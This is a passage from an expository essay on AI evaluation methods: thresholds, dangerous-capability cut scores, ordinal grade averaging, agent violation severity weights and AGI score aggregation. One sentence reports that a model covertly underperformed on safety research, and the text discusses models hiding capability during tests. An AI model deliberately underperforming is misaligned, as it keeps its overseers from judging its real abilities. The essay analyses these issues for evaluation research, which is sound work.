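The two systems appear equal at 50%, but at 95% the second has reached level 2 and the first hasn't reached level 1. The stricter standard lowers the first system's level more because its ability fades gradually. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that success on several simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, follows a logistic curve as difficulty rises, so this gradual decline is realistic.

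The OECD rules for AI require performance to be consistent and reliable but don't define either word with a percentage. If the language experts had about 67% in mind and the vision experts about 95%, their decisions would be compatible, but the two ratings of 3 would mean different things. A stated percentage would let readers tell whether the ratings meant the same thing.

No single percentage suits every purpose. A standard of 50% is convenient for statisticians because it places a system at the difficulty where it is equally likely to succeed or fail. An employer that loses far more from each failure than it gains from each success needs a much higher standard. But a high standard takes many trials to verify. An evaluator needs about 60 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a success rate exceeds 95%.

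### Score ranges and dangerous capabilities

AI developers also use cut scores to decide whether a model might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting the tests behind these decisions, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report earns full, half or no credit on each. The score measures only how well a developer explains its tests, so a report on a dangerous model can still earn full marks.

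Under one criterion, the developer must at least say whether a result could be strong evidence that the model has, or lacks, the capability of concern. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges that would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, briefly justify them, and disclose whether it chose them before or after running the test. The timing matters because a developer that sets the threshold for concern at 65% after seeing a score of 63% has learned very little from the test.

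McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Science undergraduates score 60% on it, and answering its questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A model that scores below 60% is therefore very unlikely to have expert skills. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence of expertise, so the developer should test further.

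Invented probabilities can illustrate why the evidence is so lopsided. Suppose 95% of models with the dangerous capability would score at least 60%, but so would half of those without it. If an evaluator initially gives the capability a 50% probability, a score below 60% lowers that to 9%, while a score of 60% or more raises it only to 66%. On a much harder test, a high score could be almost conclusive evidence of the capability and a low score only weak evidence against it.

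Ruling out a capability also requires that the model performed at its full ability. If poor prompts or safety training caused 30% of the capable models to score below 60%, a model with a low score would still have a 38% probability of having the capability. McCaslin and colleagues therefore also want developers to report which safeguards were active and how they tried to elicit the model's full ability. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research makes it harder to assume that a model has performed at its full ability.

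Scores near the 60% threshold need more caution. On a test of 48 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 65% will score below 60% about one time in five. An evaluator who wanted the whole 95% interval to lie below 60% could rule out the capability only if the model got 22 or fewer questions right (46%). McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report uncertainty and the number of runs, which lets readers make this calculation.

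The wording of the test can matter even more. If the 100 tasks that system C attempts were a test of this kind, C's score of 30 on the reworded version would rule out the capability, but its score on the original would not. C's users could still get dangerous help by using the original wording.

### Rounding down and rounding up

Every rule for assigning levels treats an unreliable ability as either absent, by rounding down, or complete, by rounding up.

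Rounding down is most harmful when one success is enough. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time would fail any ordinary mastery standard, but someone who could try 20 times and recognize a good answer would have an 88% chance of getting one. Rounding down can also mislead forecasters, because unreliable success at a level may be an early sign that AI will soon reach it. A forecaster who saw only the OECD's ratings of 2 for problem solving and 3 for vision would not know that language models could already handle some level 3 problems, or that three vision applications were at level 4. The OECD concludes in *From PISA to AI* that current AI is unlikely to affect jobs that require level 4 abilities. That conclusion is weaker for a job suited to one of those three applications.

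Rounding up does the most damage when people act on a system's output without checking it. An employer who took the level 3 description of language at face value would expect the model to generate correct meanings reliably, and might stop looking for invented facts. Rating AI as a whole by the best system for each ability is another form of rounding up. AI received a 3 in both language and creativity, but the creativity rating came from AlphaZero, which can't hold a conversation. A job that requires both abilities needs one system that has them or several that work well together, and the OECD acknowledges that narrow abilities may be hard to integrate.

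An evaluator who has enough test results can avoid much of this by publishing the success rate at each level alongside the system's overall rating. For the first system in the mastery example, those rates are 92%, 82%, 62%, 38% and 18%. An employer who needs 90% can see that the system reaches that rate only at level 1. A security analyst can see that it also solves nearly one in five items at level 5, which none of its possible ratings would show.

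## Turning ordered grades into numbers

Levels, rubric grades and severity ratings put results in order without measuring the distances between them. Evaluators often convert these grades to numbers anyway, to average them and compare systems by a single figure. Their choice of numbers can determine which system looks better.

### What different scales allow

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning.

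| Scale | What the numbers show | Example | Changes that keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Identity or group | Football players' numbers | Any one-to-one relabeling |
| Ordinal | Order | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order |
| Interval | Order and size of differences | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant or adding a constant |
| Ratio | All of these, and ratios | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant |

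On this view, a statistic suits a scale only if every permitted change to the scale's numbers leaves the statistic's meaning the same. Suppose a rubric has grades 1, 2 and 3. One system earns two 2s, and another earns a 1 and a 3, so both average 2. If the evaluator renumbers the grades as 1, 2 and 10, which keeps their order, the averages become 2 and 5.5. Averaging the original grades treated the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, although nobody had measured either. Medians and percentiles are safer because they depend mainly on order.

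Averaging the OECD's nine ratings of AI gives 2.4, but that figure is hard to interpret because nobody has shown that the step from level 2 to level 3 is the same size on the language scale as on the vision scale.

### Severity weights that change the ranking

Rabanser and colleagues had to choose such numbers to score the harm that agents do. In their safety tests, a language model looks for broken rules in each task and grades the severity of the violations. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.0. They then average the score of the worst violation in each task, including only tasks that had a violation.

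Suppose agents J and K each break rules on two tasks. Both of J's violations are medium, while K has one low and one high. The table compares the published weights with another set that keeps the grades in the same order.

| Weights for low, medium and high | J's average severity | K's average severity | More harmful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | K |
| 0.1, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.55 | J |

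The ranking depends on whether a medium violation is closer in severity to a low one or a high one. An evaluator could settle this by asking the people who would be harmed whether they would rather suffer two medium violations or one low and one high. Their answer would provide some of the missing information about the distances between grades.

Under the published weights, four low-severity violations are also as bad as one high-severity violation. That may be reasonable for small and large billing errors, but it is harder to accept if "low" means putting a file in the wrong folder and "high" means permanently deleting it.

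Averaging only over tasks with violations can also lower an agent's average severity when its behavior gets worse. An agent with a single high-severity violation has an average severity of 1.0. If it also committed low-severity violations on three other tasks, its average would fall to 0.44. Rabanser and colleagues correct for this in their overall safety score, which is 1 minus the product of the average severity and the share of tasks with a violation. On the 26 tasks of τ-bench, the three extra violations would lower that score from 0.96 to 0.93.

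Scores on Golsefid's rubric for unanswerable questions also depend on how the grades are spaced. A response earns 1.0 for rejecting the question or pointing out the problem, and 0.75 for expressing uncertainty without rejecting it. It earns 0.25 if it neither addresses the problem nor commits to an answer, and 0 if it answers confidently. With equal spacing, the middle grades would be 0.67 and 0.33. On Golsefid's scale, a model that expressed uncertainty about every question would score 0.75, while a model that rejected 70% of the questions and confidently answered the rest would score 0.70. Equal spacing would reverse their ranking, because the first model's score would fall to 0.67 and the second's would stay at 0.70.

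The judge used only three of the four grades, and Golsefid does not report which one went unused. Golsefid describes the average as the fraction of questions that a model correctly refused or flagged, but this is true only if no response received partial credit. On 100 questions, a score of 0.92 could come from 92 rejections and 8 confident answers, or from 68 rejections and 32 expressions of uncertainty.

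### When averaging works anyway

Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal grades often gives useful results, and saw no point in banning it. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, go further and argue that a scale's type should not determine which statistics people use. They cite simulation studies from 1966 and 1980 in which the difference between ordinal and interval scales hardly mattered for typical data, though they find the arguments in those studies somewhat ad hoc. Their main argument is that scientists have learned a great deal from averages that Stevens's rules would forbid.

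In a story Frederic Lord published in 1953, a professor who sells football shirts is accused of giving the freshmen unusually low numbers. The professor protests that the numbers are only labels, but a statistician averages them anyway and tests whether they are too low. The average makes sense because the accusation is about the numbers themselves. A severity score is supposed to measure harm, so the story supports averaging severity grades only if the numbers track the amount of harm reasonably well.

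Some psychologists are much less tolerant of treating ordered grades as ordinary numbers. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, warn that it can distort estimates of effect sizes and raise error rates. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, add that there is no sure way to detect the problem while treating the grades this way.

An evaluator can, however, compare the share of results at or above each grade to check whether different weights could reverse a particular comparison. All of J's violations are medium. Half of K's are high, and the rest are below medium. J has the larger share at medium or worse, but K has the larger share at high, so their ranking depends on the weights. An agent with one low and one medium violation would have 50% at medium or worse and none at high. Neither share is higher than J's or K's, so this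 agent would have a lower average than either under any weights that keep the grades in order.

*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) treats each answer on a happiness survey as covering a range of some continuous underlying feeling. In large samples, the estimated cumulative distributions of that feeling for two groups almost always cross, so some order-preserving change to the scale will reverse which group is happier on average. For example, whether men have become happier relative to women depends on whether happiness follows a normal or a log-normal distribution.

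*How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* replies that a reversal usually requires people to use the scale strongly non-linearly, and presents evidence that they use it approximately linearly. This is a good reason not to worry too much about happiness surveys, but it is less reassuring about severity grades, since one mistake by an agent may cost a few dollars and another may destroy a company's records.

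### Combining different abilities

Combining scores for several abilities into a total requires deciding how much each ability counts relative to the others, even if each has a sound scale of its own. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on more than a century of test results, and gives each a weight of 10%. A total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

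In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a zero for storing long-term memories then lowers a system's score no more than a zero for speed does. A slow system can still learn, but one that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. Reynolds suggests illustrative weights based mainly on how closely each ability relates to general intelligence in people.

| Ability | GPT-4, out of 10 | GPT-5, out of 10 | Reynolds's weight |
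|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 14% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8% |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 8% |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6% |

With these weights, GPT-4's total rises to about 30% and GPT-5's to about 64%. Reynolds gives memory storage a weight of only 7%, so the missing memory that prompted the objection lowers the new total less than it lowered the old one. A larger weight would lower the total more, but in an average, other abilities could still make up for the missing memory.

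The weight given to one domain can strongly affect a system's total score. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) grades a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each domain on what it calls an ordinal scale, then averages the grades, with half the weight on the cognitive domains together and half on a single sensory and motor domain. A chatbot graded 1 in every cognitive domain and 0 in the sensory and motor domain would score 0.5, and so would a robot with the opposite grades.

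#### Rules that limit compensation

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, so strength in one should not fully offset weakness in another. Fourati combines the domain scores s₁ to sₙ with a formula that can be made more or less forgiving:

total = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p give the weakest scores more influence. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean when p is −1, and approaches the lowest score as p falls without limit. Two domain scores of 100 and 20 have an ordinary average of 60, a geometric mean of 45, a harmonic mean of 33 and a minimum of 20.

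The table applies these rules to the AGI scores. Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the published total.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's combined measure | 7% | 24% |

The combined measure averages the totals for all values of p from −1 to 1. Fourati considers it a compromise between rules that hide serious weaknesses and rules that don't count real progress.

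A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's 16% therefore depends on that number, which is arbitrary. With the published domain scores, replacing GPT-5's memory score of zero with one millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%, and replacing it with 1% of full marks gives about 39%. Leaving it at zero gives 0%, although no test could distinguish a score of zero from one millionth of full marks.

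Fourati supports the combined measure by pointing out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relationship to each other.

A minimum rule avoids compensation altogether, but improvements outside the weakest domain don't change the score. The minimum is also sensitive to measurement error. If a system's true score were 80 in all ten domains and each measurement had a standard error of 5 points, its lowest measured score would average about 72. Adding domains can lower the minimum but never raise it.

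Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They describe their weights as one of many possible choices and say the total could mislead. A system with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90% despite a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine constrained by its weakest parts, which fits a minimum rule better than it fits their average.

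These choices affect only how far an incomplete system appears to be from AGI. They don't change what counts as AGI under their definition, because a system with full marks in every domain scores 100% under every rule. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the list of domains comes from an independent theory, while the weights and the method of combining scores are discretionary.

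#### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's overall reliability score as the plain average of its scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. They exclude safety because the most serious harm comes from rare events, which an average hides. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

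By their formula, that agent's safety score would be 0.99. If it scored 0.8 on each of the other three dimensions, adding the safety score would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. A perfectly safe agent with the same other scores would get exactly 0.85, so the catastrophic agent would score almost as high as the safe one.

Rabanser and colleagues treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint instead. But their safety score is an average over tasks, so a threshold of 0.95 would let the catastrophic agent pass. A separate limit on high-severity violations would be more effective.

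### Estimating the distances from data

An evaluator can estimate the distances between grades from results instead of choosing them. Bürkner and Vuorre describe three main classes of statistical model for ordered grades. Cumulative models estimate the chance of reaching each grade or better. Adjacent-category models compare each grade with the one next to it. Sequential models treat grades as steps that a test-taker must pass in turn, so they suit tasks scored by milestones.

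The graded-response model is a cumulative model that extends item response theory to items with more than two grades:

P(grade k or better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − bₖ)))

As before, θ is the system's ability and a is the item's discrimination. Each grade above the lowest has its own threshold bₖ, the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of reaching that grade or better.

Suppose a four-grade item has a discrimination of 1 and thresholds of −2, −1.5 and 2. A system with an ability of 0 has an 88% chance of reaching at least the second grade, 82% of reaching at least the third and 12% of reaching the top. The third grade's threshold is only 0.5 above the second's, while the top grade's is 3.5 above the third's. Numbering the grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 would hide how much harder the last step is.

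The partial-credit model belongs to the adjacent-category class. For two neighboring grades, it assumes:

ln(P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)) = θ − δₖ

δₖ is the difficulty of the step from grade k − 1 to grade k, which is the ability at which a system is equally likely to receive either grade. If that difficulty is 1, a system with an ability of 2 is about 2.7 times as likely to receive the higher grade as the lower one.

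These models estimate the spacing between grades from the results, and they can put items with different rubrics on one scale. They can also expose a faulty rubric. If a judge never assigns one of the grades, as happened in Golsefid's study, the results contain no information about that grade's place on the scale, and the evaluator would normally merge it with an adjacent grade.

The estimates require many graded responses, preferably from many more systems than the four in Golsefid's study. They also require assuming a shape for the curve and, usually, a single underlying ability. Bond and Lang's finding applies here too, since a different assumption about the underlying distribution could reverse a comparison of averages.

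An even more basic limit is that these models measure how hard a grade is to reach, which may have little to do with how much it is worth. A model fitted to severity ratings could show that high-severity violations are rare, but to estimate how much damage each one does, an evaluator needs evidence about its consequences.

#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organization Epoch AI uses a related method to combine whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The estimates have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets both by assigning fixed values to two anchor models, much as the freezing and boiling points of water once defined the Celsius scale. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that one anchor is GPT-5, with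 a value of 150, and that the calibration data cover about 165 models.

Gringras and Salahshoor used the index to measure how far academic studies of language models lag behind the technology. The median paper's models were 10.45 points below the best model available when the researchers tested them. That gap is about 1.3 times the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

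Comparing two gaps in this way is valid on an interval scale, because different anchors would stretch or shrink both by the same factor. It would not make sense to call a model at 150 twice as capable as one at 75, because the scale's zero is arbitrary.

Even with the anchors, ten points may represent different amounts of improvement on different parts of the scale. The spacing depends on the assumed relationship between capability and benchmark scores, and another assumption might fit the data about as well while stretching one part of the scale. Gringras and Salahshoor use two other scales as checks, the Chatbot Arena ratings and the Artificial Analysis intelligence index. These checks are useful, but all three scales reduce a model to one number, so two models with the same value may be good at different things.

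### A profile or a single number

An evaluator who publishes a profile with no total doesn't have to decide how much memory is worth compared with mathematics. Readers can see a zero that an average would hide, and can apply weights that suit their own work. A company that transcribes calls, for example, may care much more about auditory processing than about mathematics.

But anyone choosing one system must still weigh its strengths against its weaknesses. Without a formula, they will do this in their heads, perhaps differently for each system, and nobody else will be able to check their reasoning. A total with published weights shows how the dimensions were weighed and applies the same weights to every system. When everyone uses the same total, it is also harder for a developer to promote only the dimension on which its system does best.

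The weights are easier to defend when they come from the decision itself. Prunty and colleagues asked employees which capabilities mattered most in their work, reasoning that experts may be poor at predicting what an AI system can do but are well placed to describe what their own job requires. However, they define the levels separately for each capability, so anyone computing a weighted total has to assume that one level of memory is comparable to one level of social understanding.

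For many decisions, it is best to set minimum standards first and use a total afterward. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organization could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from pilot to production. A weighted total could then help it choose among the agents that qualify. Because the minimums apply first, an excellent score in one area can't make up for an unacceptable score in another.

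### Testing whether a ranking survives

Suppose three agents meet a company's minimum standards and have these scores:

| Agent | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| M | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| N | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

N scores below L on every dimension, so no set of weights can put N ahead of L. The company can drop N without discussing weights, but the order of L and M depends on the weights.

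| Weights for consistency, predictability and robustness | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.817 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 0.840 | 0.790 | 0.770 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.788 | 0.813 | 0.725 |

The most useful figure is the weight at which the ranking of L and M changes. If predictability and robustness split the remaining weight equally, L and M tie when consistency has a weight of 40%. The company then only has to decide whether consistency deserves more or less than 40%, which is much easier than agreeing on exact weights.

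An evaluator could also try every possible set of weights. L leads M in 62.5% of them, but that isn't the probability that L is better, because it includes weights nobody would choose, such as 98% for robustness. For the AGI score, Reynolds recommends a more selective version that reports the equally weighted total beside a total whose weights are based on evidence from human intelligence, with a range showing how the second total changes as its assumptions vary.

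The AGI scores pass one such test. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten abilities, so it can't rank lower under any average that weights the abilities the same way for both models. The size of its lead, however, depends on the weights. If each weight could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's total could range from 43.5% to 70.5%, and GPT-4's from 15.5% to 38.5%.

The evaluator can test the numbers assigned to grades and the rule that combines them in the same way. Under a minimum rule, for example, M beats L by 0.75 to 0.70. The evaluator should also allow for sampling error. With equal weights, L leads M by only 0.017. If each total had an independent standard error of 0.02, the difference would have one of about 0.028, and the company would have little reason to prefer L even if everyone agreed on the weights.
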